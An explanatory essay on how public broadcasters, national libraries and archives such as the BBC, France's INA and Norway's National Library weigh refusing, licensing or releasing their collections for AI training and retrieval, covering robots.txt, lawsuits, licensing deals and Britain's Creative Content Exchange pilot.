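# Public broadcasters, national libraries and archives as stewards of AI training data

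## What these institutions hold and why AI developers want it

Public broadcasters, national libraries and archives make or keep much of what a country has printed, filmed and broadcast, and the public pays for most of that work. Developers of artificial intelligence want this material to train their systems. They use very large amounts of text to train language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and recordings to train speech recognisers. Developers have collected most of their text from the open web. Much of what public institutions hold was never put online or is restricted there, so the institutions can give developers access to it, sell them access or refuse it.

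### Who they are and what they are for

A public service broadcaster has a legal duty to serve the whole public and is usually funded by a fee, a levy or the state. Britain's BBC operates under a Royal Charter and gets most of its money from the television licence, a charge on viewers. Archives Hub's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* dates the licence to the return of television after the Second World War. Public broadcasters' mandates typically require accuracy, impartiality and universal service, which means programmes that everyone can receive, with something in them for everyone. French law requires the national broadcasters to be honest, pluralist and independent.

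A national library collects published works through legal deposit, which legally requires publishers to give it copies of what they publish. In Norway, publishers must usually provide three copies of a physical publication, and up to seven for some types, according to the National Library of Norway's *Legal deposit*. The duty covers broadcasts, films, music and websites as well as books and newspapers. The National Library of Norway's *Strategy* defines the library's mandate as collecting, preserving and making available published content in all media. The culture ministry funds the library, whose operating budget for 2025 was 859.1 million kroner, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*.

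Legal deposit is meant to preserve a record of what a society published, so libraries collect publications regardless of their accuracy. People who call a national collection "trusted" text often confuse the trustworthiness of the library with that of its contents.

Audiovisual and web archives do for broadcasts and websites what libraries do for print. The largest in Europe is probably France's Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which the state created in 1974 when it broke up its single broadcasting organisation. INA preserves the public broadcasters' archives and runs legal deposit for radio, television and the audiovisual part of the web. It also does research, teaching and production. Its president, Fabrice Lacroix, told a parliamentary inquiry in February 2026 that INA costs each French person 1.50 euros a year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026). In 2022 it received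 88.6 million euros in public funding and earned another 22.1 million, partly by selling clips to programme makers, so supplying material for payment is not new to an institution like this.

The same hearing brought out a gap in INA's mandate, which does not include the broadcasters' statutory duties of honesty and pluralism even though INA now publishes widely on social media. Agnès Chauveau, its deputy head, answered that internal rules impose the same standards, and Lacroix said he would welcome a discussion of formal ones. Broadcasters, archives and libraries overlap in other ways too. INA employs about 25 journalists, the BBC keeps its own archive, and Norway's library receives everything the public broadcaster NRK transmits.

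### What is in the collections

At the end of 2023, INA held 27,498,595 hours of radio and television, according to its *Rapport d'activités 2023* (2024). About 25 million of those hours came in under legal deposit and other heritage mandates. INA cannot sell all of its holdings, since only 2.5 million hours belong to the archive of public broadcasting and to collections that it manages commercially. The deposit grows by 1.5 million hours a year, according to slides by Alquier, a member of INA's staff, in *IA x INA*. That is consistent with the 179 channels and stations that the deposit covers around the clock, a figure given in INA's *Collection, preservation, and documentation of audiovisual heritage*. INA also holds a web archive of more than 16,000 sites. *Institut national de l'audiovisuel*, a profile by the international association of web archives (IIPC), counts 158 billion versions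 of web addresses in it since 1996, many of them repeated copies of the same page.

The Norwegian collection has fewer hours of recordings but is much stronger in print. On 31 December 2025 the National Library of Norway had 788,210 books in digital form, 4.6 million newspaper issues, 2.6 million radio files, 1.8 million television files and 54.9 billion archived web addresses. About 80 per cent of new deposits now arrive as digital files. The 2025 radio deposit was 131,400 hours, covering every hour of the year on fifteen national channels.

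The public figures for the BBC are rougher. The Royal Television Society reported in 2023 that the BBC archive was moving 15 million physical items to a store in Kent. Learning on Screen's *How to access BBC archive content* describes the digitised part as millions of radio and television programmes, which member educational institutions can order. At that time, the public could watch about 33,000 clips on the BBC Rewind website.

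Hours, issues and physical items cannot be added into one total, and none of them measures how many usable words a collection contains. Developers want the collections mostly for the kind of material in them. Books and newspapers were edited before printing, and libraries hold them in long unbroken runs, while the web has little from before the 1990s. Brygfjeld, the Norwegian library's special adviser on AI, writes in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that the library has digitised nearly all books published in the country. A crawler will not find most of them. According to Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers, the library may show books published up to and including 2005 to readers with a Norwegian internet address, who can read them online but normally cannot download or print them. The library counts 463,636 books as available throughout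 Norway, far fewer than it has scanned.

Broadcast archives add speech and, increasingly, transcripts of it. When BBC staff searched their archive for the phrase "we're in it together", one result was a clip of a character in the soap opera *EastEnders* saying those words. Such a search works only if a person or program has linked the words to the moment in the recording. Developers need recordings with matching text to build speech recognisers. Broadcasts also contain regional accents, interviews and unscripted talk, which are scarce in audiobooks.

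Brygfjeld argues that a model trained mostly on data from English-speaking cultures will reflect those cultures, and that Norway therefore needs models trained on enough Norwegian. The argument is stronger for Norwegian, which has a large printed record, than for the Sámi languages of the far north, where Brygfjeld concedes that digital text is scarce and, for some of them, insufficient. The shortage was partly technical, because Sámi uses letters that Norwegian lacks and the software that turns page scans into text read Sámi books and newspapers badly. The library reports in its annual report that new recognition models have largely solved this problem. But the same report still lists a lack of training data as the limit on its Sámi models, and an archive can't supply text that was never published.

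Finally, a catalogued item has a date, a title and a source. INA stores these descriptions with its recordings. According to JournalismAI's *Mapping 10 years of French broadcast news*, INA's site data.ina.fr uses AI to analyse nearly 2 million hours of radio and television, and charts trends such as the balance of men and women on air and changes in news vocabulary. These charts require reliable dates and channel names. A developer can use the same records to select one period or dialect, remove duplicates, or find out whose permission is missing.

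Broadcasters know that AI developers want their archives. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), their association, called archives "valuable sources of high-quality data for AI training" in the summary of its *Public Service Media Archives* (2025). Declercq (2026), head of archives at the Swiss broadcaster RSI, writes in *Neck-Deep in Digital Oil?* that both large technology companies and developers with ties to the broadcasters have shown interest, and weighs the possible revenue against the risk to public trust. Both sources give the holders' view, and the EBU's description of the data as "high-quality" still needs to be tested by comparing a model trained with the material to one trained without it.

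### From a published article to a model

An article in a Norwegian regional newspaper about the closing of a ferry route can reach an AI developer in two ways. A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, may find it on the newspaper's website, or someone may supply it as a file. The National Library of Norway's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the library receives all Norwegian newspapers digitally, so it has a copy of the article even if the newspaper blocks crawlers. Holding that copy does not by itself entitle the library to pass it on, since the rights normally stay with the newspaper and its writers.

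The crawled copy includes menus, advertisements and a cookie notice. The developer removes these, discards near-identical copies (a news agency's report may appear in dozens of papers), and filters for language and quality. A deposited file usually needs less cleaning and comes with its date and title, although text scanned from an old newspaper contains recognition errors. The developer then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds it to a corpus, a body of text or recordings prepared for training or research.

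Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, which the model no longer consults afterwards. The model receives the opening of the ferry story and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows as *p* shrinks. The training program changes the internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the step across the whole corpus. One article leaves only a tiny shift in a very large set of numbers. The model may have learned a little about ferries, or about how Norwegian journalists build a sentence, but it keeps no record that this newspaper was the source. However, a model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word if they occur many times in the corpus.

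The resulting model often becomes a base model, which another developer trains further. Whatever the ferry story contributed carries over into the new model. If the newspaper objects a year later, the developer can leave the article out of the next corpus, but removing its influence from models already in circulation is very hard.

Retrieval, by contrast, means fetching a document when a user asks a question, so that the model can draw on it in its answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether the ferry still runs, the system searches for relevant pages, finds the article and gives its text to the model along with the question. This does not change the model's internal numbers. If the newspaper corrects the article in the morning, an answer that afternoon can include the correction. The answer can also name the newspaper and link to it, though a reader who has the answer may see no reason to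 click.

An institution may reasonably want its material used for retrieval but not for training, or the reverse. A broadcaster with a duty of accuracy might accept retrieval, which can keep its name and corrections attached to the text, but object to training, which loses both. A library that wants computers to handle a small language well needs training above all, because retrieving a page to answer a question does little for a model that handles the language poorly. Permission for one use should not be taken as permission for the other, and developers have to some extent separated their crawlers by use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs GPTBot to collect pages for training and OAI-SearchBot for its search features, and a website can allow either one alone. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes. A site that blocks the search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's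 search answers, except perhaps as a bare link. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also runs separate crawlers for training (ClaudeBot) and search, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

Websites express these choices in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Three lines are enough to turn away both companies' training crawlers:

```
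User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers, and the slash in the third stands for the whole site. The file does not name OAI-SearchBot, so that crawler may still access the site.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard behind it, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they are "not a form of access authorization". OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply when a ChatGPT user's question triggers a visit, because a person started it. A site that wants to prevent those visits too has to block them on its own servers.

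Crawlers cannot reach scanned books or tapes held in storage, so developers can't get them unless the institution provides access. A public broadcaster's news site, however, is open to crawlers unless the broadcaster acts to block them.

Institutions that make a choice have taken four approaches. Some refuse access by blocking crawlers and declining to hand over files. Others license material to developers for payment, under contracts that can treat training and retrieval separately. Some release material for anyone to use, as the National Library of Norway does with text and speech data that copyright does not protect. A few build their own models. The Norwegian parliament has given the same library this task, and the library now has an agreement that covers newspaper articles at least a year old.

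## The case for refusing access

Institutions that refuse AI developers access usually give several reasons at once. In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity, an American company whose chatbot searches the web and writes answers from what it finds. According to the BBC's own news report, it sent one letter complaining of copyright infringement, inaccurate answers, damage to its audience's trust and crawling against its instructions. It also asked for compensation, which would settle only some of those complaints.

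Decisions to refuse access mix four concerns: rights, accuracy, bargaining power and the cost of answering crawlers' requests. The cost seems to be a bigger problem for libraries and museums than for broadcasters. Each concern needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Permission

In October 2023 the BBC announced that it was blocking AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI and Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies for anyone to use. Many developers have trained models on these copies, so a block on OpenAI alone would have left BBC pages available through Common Crawl. The wider block also made the copies less complete for academics who use them to study the web. CNN, The New York Times and Reuters also blocked crawlers, according to Computing's *BBC to explore generative AI in journalism*.

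The BBC justified its block on public interest grounds as well as copyright. Needham and O'Hanlon (2024), in *Some suggestions to improve robots.txt*, quote the corporation as saying that it did not believe scraping its content without permission to train generative models was in the public interest, and that it wanted "a more structured and sustainable approach" with technology companies. The BBC was therefore objecting to scraping without agreed terms, not to AI itself. Its terms of service require permission for any use of the content on its websites, including metadata.

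The argument for asking permission first is stronger for training than for most kinds of copying. A website that republishes an article without permission can take it down, but training is hard to undo. Compensating the owner afterwards does not restore their choice to refuse.

It is harder to establish how much the developers took. Five British news organisations, including the BBC, wrote in an open letter in 2026 that their reporting and archives "have become foundational training material for AI systems", as IBC reported. Kate Gilchrist, head of content and legal operations at Australia's national broadcaster, the ABC, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the ABC had no conclusive evidence of scraping but thought it likely, according to Reuters' *Australia’s ABC rejects AI copyright carveout, believes already been scraped* (2026). Developers rarely publish full lists of what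 they trained on, so an owner can have good reason to suspect that its material was used but be unable to prove it. Unlike blocking or payment, a duty to disclose sources would help with this.

In November 2024 CBC/Radio-Canada, Canada's public broadcaster, joined Torstar, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press in suing OpenAI in Ontario. They allege that OpenAI copied their journalism to train its models, bypassed technical measures meant to protect it and broke their terms of use. They want damages and an order requiring OpenAI to stop. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the United States, but in November 2025 the Ontario court ruled that it could hear the case. The court has not decided in that ruling whether training on the articles infringes copyright.

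South Korea's three main terrestrial broadcasters sued Naver, the country's largest search company, in January 2025 over the use of their news to train its HyperCLOVA models. KBS and MBC are public broadcasters, while SBS is commercial and unrelated to the Australian broadcaster of the same name. The suit shows that disputes of this kind are not always between national institutions and American companies. Naver builds models that handle Korean well, and Norway's national library supplies Norwegian text for much the same purpose. The broadcasters evidently think a developer needs permission to use their work even when its models serve the national language.

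Libraries can refuse access to some types of user and not others. The KB, the national library of the Netherlands, does not allow commercial developers to harvest its websites to train AI. Those sites include Delpher, which offers digitised Dutch newspapers, books and magazines from the seventeenth century onwards. Copyright has expired in much of this material, so it cannot fully justify the refusal, and for the older pages the library has to rely on its terms of use and robots.txt. The distinction between commercial and other users is also hard to enforce, because a university can publish a corpus that a company then downloads, or release a model that a company uses as its base model.

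### Who should do the policing

An owner who refuses still has to make the refusal stick. Needham and O'Hanlon, both BBC engineers, give four reasons why robots.txt is a poor tool for this:

- New AI crawlers keep appearing, and a publisher has to notice each one and add it to the file.
- A crawler declares its own name and can easily give a false one.
- The file offers no adequate way to state which uses the owner allows. This matters in the European Union, where owners can reserve their rights against text and data mining (automated analysis, which includes much AI training) by machine-readable means.
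- Some crawlers ignore the file altogether.

The engineers want publishers to be able to give instructions by purpose, for example allowing every search engine to index a page but forbidding every developer to train on it. Publishers would then not have to keep a list of names. These instructions would not stop disguised crawlers, and the engineers accept that any technical signal needs legal backing.

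In Australia these shortcomings became a political issue in autumn 2026. The government had ruled out a text and data mining exception a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news*, reports that Anthropic accepted the decision but asked a parliamentary committee for a "narrow form of conditional approval" for training. Under its proposal, developers could train on copyrighted Australian material unless the rights holder had blocked their crawlers with robots.txt. Anthropic also said it was "open" to supporting Australian creators.

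SBS, Australia's multicultural public broadcaster, rejected the idea in its own submission. It told the committee that "robots.txt mechanisms are routinely ignored or bypassed" and that "the onus should be on AI companies to avoid wrongdoing". It added that rights holders are left to monitor for new training crawlers and block each one. A few days later Gilchrist, speaking for the ABC, said the broadcaster "cannot scour the internet" to opt out on every site where its material appears.

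Parliament could address SBS's first complaint, which is about compliance, by penalising developers that ignore a robots.txt file. Anthropic's scheme might go a little way towards this if developers that ignored the file lost their approval. But penalties would not help the ABC with copies on other sites, because a robots.txt file governs a website, not a work. When an ABC report appears on another publisher's site, or someone uploads an ABC programme to a video platform, the crawler will find that site's rules, which the ABC does not control.

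A serious argument against requiring permission is that a large language model learns from the writing of millions of people and organisations, most of whom a developer either could not find or would owe less than the cost of negotiating. A permission rule excludes all of their work by default, whereas an opt-out rule includes it. Gilchrist answered that copyright law is "completely adequate" and that AI companies can negotiate for the licences they need. That is convincing for the ABC, which has a legal department and a large body of material under one name, but much less so for a defunct local newspaper. The ABC's experience therefore can't settle what the general rule should be.

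The evidence shows that some crawlers evade controls, but not whether they do so routinely. Needham and O'Hanlon cite news reports from 2024 of several AI companies bypassing robots.txt. In its letter to Perplexity, the BBC wrote that it had disallowed two of the company's crawlers and that Perplexity was "clearly not respecting robots.txt". Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, had denied such accusations the year before. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a judge in a separate case found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get round access controls and obtain material from the discussion site Reddit. That finding let the case proceed but did not decide it. Some disagreements may also be about definitions. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes a visit prompted by a user's question from an automatic crawl, while the publisher still sees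 a program it tried to block reading the page.

Opt-outs have lost political support in Britain too. The government said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred an opt-out, and Baroness Keeley, who chairs a House of Lords committee on media, said an opt-out would have been "unworkable" and unfair to individual rights holders (Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)).

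### Accuracy and trust

The BBC objected both to Perplexity's use of its content and to the chatbot's output, which it said reproduced that content "verbatim". It demanded that Perplexity stop using the content, delete any copies and propose compensation. If Perplexity did not comply, the BBC might seek an injunction, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup Perplexity over content scraping*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Hersey reported in *Perplexity AI, BBC spat pits copyright against Google monopoly accusations* (2025) that the BBC had never before threatened a generative AI company in this way. Perplexity replied that the BBC would do anything "to preserve Google's illegal monopoly", but did not explain how Google was connected to the dispute.

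Part of the argument depends on the difference between training and retrieval. The BBC alleged that Perplexity had used its material to train Sonar, the company's standard model. Perplexity says that it does not build foundation models (large general-purpose models trained from scratch) and therefore does not use website content for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. This does not rule out further training of another developer's base model, or retrieval, in which the model is given an article's text when it answers. Retrieval explains verbatim passages at least as easily as training does. If retrieval produced them, a ban on training would not have prevented it.

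The BBC also relied on its own research from earlier in 2025, which found that four popular chatbots, including Perplexity's, summarised news stories inaccurately. It judged that 17 per cent of Perplexity's answers contained significant errors, according to The Decoder's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action over alleged unauthorized use*. The BBC is a party to the dispute and marked the answers itself, and developers have replaced their models several times since. Still, a broadcaster with a duty of accuracy could not tolerate anything near that error rate in its own bulletins. Readers who see the BBC named as the source may well blame it for the mistakes. In its letter, the BBC called such output "highly damaging" because it undermined trust among audiences, including the licence fee payers who fund the broadcaster.

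That last point matters more to a public broadcaster than to most publishers. Matt Brittin, the BBC's director general, told MPs in July 2026 that the BBC was the most trusted news provider at home and abroad, but that only 80 per cent of households were paying the licence fee (Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). A week later he accepted before a Lords committee that trust in the BBC had fallen a little further in the past year or so (Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). Viscount Colville, a former BBC employee, asked him whether young people watch BBC material on other platforms without recognising it, and so see no reason to pay. "That is some of it," Brittin replied. They were discussing video platforms, but the same worry applies to chatbots, because someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a BBC investigation has benefited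 from the licence fee, perhaps without noticing.

Brittin's evidence also contains the best argument against refusal. He defended the BBC's presence on YouTube by asking whether a broadcaster should stay on its own platforms "and dwindle into irrelevance" while its audience goes elsewhere. He also wants the BBC to remain on X, despite concerns about the platform's algorithm, because he sees BBC journalism as "an antidote" to misinformation there. The same reasoning seems to apply to chatbots.

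For the BBC, the difference between YouTube and a chatbot is probably control over the wording. YouTube shows the BBC's report as the BBC edited it, under the BBC's name, whereas a chatbot rewrites it. Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, told the peers that the corporation needs "attribution and prominence" when it distributes its content on other platforms. A chatbot that quoted the BBC accurately, named it clearly and incorporated its corrections would largely meet that demand. Accuracy therefore seems a better reason for setting conditions than for refusing outright, especially if a chatbot without access to the BBC relies on worse sources.

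Inaccuracy sometimes needs a remedy other than blocking or licensing access. In January 2025, after a complaint from the BBC, Apple suspended an AI feature that had generated false headlines when it summarised groups of notifications from the BBC News app. Blocking crawlers would not have prevented the errors, because the BBC itself had sent the notifications to users' phones, and a licence fee would not have corrected them.

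### Refusal as a bargaining position

Refusal also gives a broadcaster something to bargain with. Developers that can take material for nothing have little reason to pay for it.

In an open letter, five British news organisations announced a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). Its members are the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, The Daily Telegraph and Sky News. *BBC, FT and others unite to tackle ‘urgent questions’ raised by AI* (Hockley, 2026) reported its formation on 2 March. The members want shared technical standards for how AI systems use journalism, and licensing frameworks that make it easier for developers to obtain permission. They also want publishers to keep practical control of their content and to receive "fair value" when developers use it. SPUR intends to support the creation of tools to protect content where these do not yet exist.

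The coalition wants developers to have access to good journalism through channels where someone has cleared the rights, so its position is not a boycott. The Financial Times already had a deal with OpenAI when it helped to found the group. A publisher that refuses access alone may simply be replaced, and acting together gives members some protection against this. A developer that cannot have the BBC's account of an election can buy a rival's, and it will lose little unless the BBC's material is very hard to replace. Common standards make it harder for developers to play publishers off against each other, though each member can still sign its own contract.

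SPUR's programme is also a fair guide to the BBC's present policy. The BBC is refusing access to AI crawlers for now through robots.txt and requires permission for use of its content, but it supports common rules under which developers could get that permission.

Australia's ABC and SBS both asked Parliament to strengthen their bargaining position by extending the news bargaining incentive to AI companies. The scheme is designed to push large digital platforms into commercial deals with Australian media. SBS had reason to distrust purely voluntary deals, which platforms can stop making whenever they choose. In a submission to the Productivity Commission, SBS (2025) cited reports that Meta would not renew its deals with Australian news media and that Google was dropping deals with publishers.

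According to Stan, the ABC also argued that copyright, defamation and privacy law should apply to AI developers as it does to news organisations. It called the present arrangement "anti-competitive" and warned of the "cannibalisation" of Australian news, in which a chatbot uses journalists' reports and draws away readers who would otherwise have visited news sites. The argument about lost readers is stronger for commercial newspapers than for the ABC, which is government-funded and carries no advertising on its domestic services, so a lost visit does not directly reduce its income. The ABC still risks losing some of its audience, which would weaken the case for its budget.

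Events earlier in the year suggest that the ABC would accept the right offer. In July 2026 its managing director, Hugh Marks, told journalists that Anthropic was in commercial negotiations to pay for ABC content to train its models, and was particularly interested in radio and other audio. Anthropic denied being in such negotiations, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content* (2026). Whether or not the talks took place, Marks's remarks implied that the ABC did not oppose training in principle.

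Lawsuits can serve the same end. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. A plaintiff may sincerely want a ruling on copying and still accept a contract, so a lawsuit alone does not show which motive is stronger.

If an institution refuses access in order to bargain, the obvious remedy is a good enough contract or a law that makes developers negotiate. Payment on other terms may not be enough. In October 2026, publishers and other rights holders wrote to Australia's prime minister to oppose reported proposals to protect AI developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals. They objected that such schemes would let developers take content without permission and lower the price that owners could negotiate (News/Media Alliance, 2026). The signatories were turning down possible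 income to keep the right to refuse. For them, at least, that right and their bargaining power depend on each other.

### The cost of answering crawlers

A museum or library that is glad for anyone to use its collection may still have to block crawlers to keep its website running. Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of New York University and the University of Exeter, surveyed 43 galleries, libraries, archives and museums for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025). Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic. Of those, 27 attributed it to crawlers collecting AI training data, and another seven thought such crawlers might be contributing.

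These numbers show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Institutions whose websites had failed were probably more willing to answer a survey about failing websites, and respondents had to identify the crawlers from server logs, where a program can hide its identity.

Online catalogues are especially exposed to crawlers because they create many of their pages on request. Suppose a museum lets visitors filter its collection by ten periods, twenty kinds of object and thirty places. Choosing one of each gives 6,000 possible pages of results. A human visitor might open five of them, but a crawler that follows every link will request them all, and each request makes the server search its database again. If several crawlers arrive together and return every week, a small institution has to pay for more capacity or accept a slower site for everyone.

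The cheapest way to reduce traffic is often to offer the whole collection as a single file, which a developer can download once instead of requesting each page separately. This suits an institution that has out-of-copyright material and no objection to its use, but not a broadcaster that wants to be asked first, because the file would give developers the material it is trying to withhold. Licensing may satisfy that broadcaster, but a contract with one developer does not reduce traffic from the others.

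Institutions can also limit how quickly any visitor may request pages, or use a firewall that blocks traffic resembling a crawler's. Both methods respond to a visitor's behaviour, so they can catch programs that give a false name, but they can also shut out researchers who legitimately collect data in bulk. National libraries have their own reason to worry, because they use crawlers to preserve their countries' websites, and a site that rejects every automated visitor may reject theirs too.

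## The case for licensing to AI companies

An institution that blocks crawlers earns nothing from doing so and still has to pay for the defences. Bots are imposing "substantial costs" on cultural institutions, according to a white paper described in the Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026). Supporters of licensing argue that a contract, unlike refusal, can bring payment, credit for the source and some control over what a developer does with the material. They add that developers will train their models anyway, and will use worse data if the good collections stay closed.

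### Money, credit and control

The BBC needs money. It has reported deficits despite cutting back, and the number of households paying the licence fee is falling again, according to S&P Global's *BBC 2026* (2026). INA is short of money too. Lacroix told the French inquiry in February 2026 that its commercial income had levelled off since 2024, after rising from 15.8 million euros in 2016 to 22.1 million in 2022. Inflation had also reduced the real value of its public funding. INA would have had about 12 million euros more in 2022 if the 89 million it received in 2015 had kept pace with prices.

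The known prices for AI licences come from private publishers. Tobitt reports that Meta will pay News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's deal with the publisher of The Times of India could be worth around $5 million a year. If INA could get as much as the Indian publisher, it would receive about a fifth of its 2022 commercial income, but less than 5 per cent of the 103 million euros in public funding planned for it in 2026. The comparison is rough, since newspapers sell new reporting every day and most of INA's material is old. Still, it suggests that AI licences could add to an archive's commercial income but would not replace its public funding.

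Institutions can secure credit much more easily for retrieval than for training. A retrieval licence can require a chatbot to name the broadcaster and link to its report. Under a training licence, the developer can do little more than list the institution among its sources. A broadcaster that mainly wants audiences to recognise its work would gain little from a training licence alone.

Licensing also gives an institution only limited control. A contract binds only the company that signs it, and the institution has to discover any breach itself. It can't easily tell from a finished model whether the developer used a recording for an agreed purpose. A right to inspect the developer's records would help, though the BBC is more likely to win one than a county archive is.

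The claim that developers will take the material anyway is convincing for websites. According to Verdict, some BBC executives feared in 2024 that AI companies had already scraped the corporation's content. If they were right, blocking came too late for those pages, and a licence might at least bring in some money. The claim is weakest for material that has never been online, where refusal still works and owners have the most to sell.

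Licensing also depends on other owners refusing to let AI companies use their work for free. In Tobitt (2026), *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, Tom West gives three reasons why AI companies will pay. West runs Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), a British non-profit that licenses publishers' work. He says that tools that block crawlers are making good content scarcer, and that lawsuits are making a licence look quicker and easier than a dispute. He adds that developers know they need human writing while the web is "gradually filling up with crap". West has an interest in promoting licences, but his first reason is plausible, and it implies that prices will fall if blocking stops working.

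His second reason depends on what the law turns out to require. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright House of Lords Committee sets out licensing first approach* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee warned in March 2026 that continued uncertainty was holding back a functioning licensing market. A developer that expects a court or parliament to allow free training has good reason to wait before paying.

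### Who has signed

Public broadcasters and archives appear to have sold very little to AI companies so far. The recent deals Tobitt picked out in October 2026 all involve private publishers, including CNN and Reach, which signed with Google, and Australia's Nine Entertainment, which signed with Microsoft. Publishers' deals commonly cover retrieval. West says many contracts are confidential, so some public institutions may have signed without announcing it. The ABC's managing director spoke openly of negotiations over training, but Anthropic denied they were taking place. The Norwegian library's agreement with newspapers and the agreements behind the Dutch model GPT-NL are different because they serve publicly funded models.

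INA has the material and the sales staff for such a deal, but there is no public sign of one. Lacroix mentioned none in the account of INA's finances that opened his evidence, although he called for investment to keep its lead in using AI. Any sale would probably have to come from the 2.5 million hours that INA manages commercially, about a tenth of what it holds. In 2025 some French deputies proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would have required INA to protect its archives from "pillage" for training generative AI. That wording seems aimed at unauthorised copying and would not have ruled out a paid licence.

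The Financial Times reported that in 2024 the BBC was talking to technology companies about selling access to its archive for AI training. Verdict's summary of the report names Amazon as one company that had met the broadcaster. According to Arab News' *Britain’s BBC considers building in-house AI model*, the BBC responded that it had "no agreement with any organization to use its archive" to train commercial generative AI tools, which left open whether talks had taken place. The BBC also confirmed that it was considering building its own language model, trained on BBC text and available only to the BBC.

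Those talks do not appear to have led to a training deal. Since then the BBC has threatened to sue Perplexity and helped to found SPUR, the publishers' coalition on licensing standards. The BBC seems to have shifted its focus from finding a buyer to shaping how content is licensed.

The BBC's commercial arm, BBC Studios, still sells footage in the older way, as clips for customers to show to an audience. *Archive meets the algorithm* (Fry, 2026) reports that BBC Motion Gallery offers around 200,000 clips online and draws on more than a million hours of recordings. It describes growing demand from YouTube producers, podcasters and social media publishers. AI serves as a search tool, for instance to find a footballer in an old entertainment interview. Dominic Walker of BBC Studios told Fry that short licences suit these customers badly, because a video may find new viewers years after its release.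 A training licence has a similar difficulty, since a model can remain in use long after the contract ends.

Motion Gallery's partner is Getty Images, a commercial picture agency that signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI in June 2026. *Getty opens its archive to ChatGPT as OpenAI deal sends shares soaring* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the deal brings Getty's photographs into ChatGPT and that Getty's shares rose by as much as 108 per cent. Nothing in that description suggests that the deal covers BBC footage, but a broadcaster that sells through an agency needs to know whether its contract lets the agency pass material on to AI companies.

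Declercq, who heads the archives at the Swiss broadcaster RSI, gives several reasons besides price for broadcasters to hesitate. The law may restrict how they can make money from publicly funded assets. Agreements with outside suppliers may limit what they can pass on, and data protection law covers the people who appear in the recordings. He argues that working with an AI company can bring a broadcaster goodwill as well as revenue, but can also damage public trust if people think the broadcaster has compromised its journalism. INA has a lot of trust to lose, as Lacroix cited a study in which 91 per cent of internet users said they trusted what it publishes on social media.

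Declercq also asks whether archives that hold a society's memory should feed systems that may perpetuate bias or weaken democratic debate, and how broadcasters can respect programme-makers' intentions. A good contract can deal with many of the legal problems but helps less with these questions. Someone who spoke to a reporter about a factory closure in 1978 agreed to appear on the evening news, and paying the broadcaster does not establish that this person would have agreed to help train a speech model. To address this, the broadcaster would have to either search for contributors, which is rarely practical for thousands of hours of recordings, or leave some kinds of recording out of the sale.

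### The Creative Content Exchange

Britain is testing whether a shared marketplace would make such sales easier. The government announced the marketplace, called the Creative Content Exchange, in June 2025. The Natural History Museum in London is hosting the pilot with the culture ministry and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The procurement notice on Find a Tender (2026) describes the project as a "small, closed pilot". Harbr Group won the £500,000 contract for the platform, according to Stotles' *Creative Content Exchange Platform*.

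The government named twelve institutions for the pilot, which the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) lists:

- four national or university collections of documents, books and records: the National Archives, the National Library of Scotland, Historic England, and Oxford University's gardens, libraries and museums
- eight museums, galleries and gardens: the Imperial War Museums, the Natural History Museum, the National Portrait Gallery, the Royal Armouries, Kew Gardens, Royal Museums Greenwich, the Science Museum Group and the V&A

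The list includes no broadcaster, nor the British Library. Yet in January 2026 Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, had named the BBC and the British Library as institutions with a "gold-mine of content and data". She told peers that a lack of trust and incentives kept such institutions from sharing, according to Pinsent Masons' *How the Creative Content Exchange plays into UK AI policy* (2026).

The standard contract, UKRI's *Agreement for Participation in the Creative Content Exchange Project* (2026), sets out how a sale works:

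1. The supplier, for example a museum, chooses its material and clears the rights at its own expense. It then uploads the files or connects its own database to the platform.
2. The Natural History Museum decides which organisations may browse the platform. Companies, universities, charities and government bodies can apply, but individuals acting for themselves cannot. Approved organisations may see samples before they sign a licence.
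3. The supplier decides whether to accept each buyer. It has to approve a request unless it reasonably sees a material risk to itself, its content or the project, and it must consult the Natural History Museum before turning anyone down.
4. The supplier and the buyer sign a licence directly with each other. The supplier sets the terms, and the Natural History Museum has no duty to check whether they protect it.
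5. The supplier sends the invoice and collects the money. It pays no fee for taking part in the pilot.

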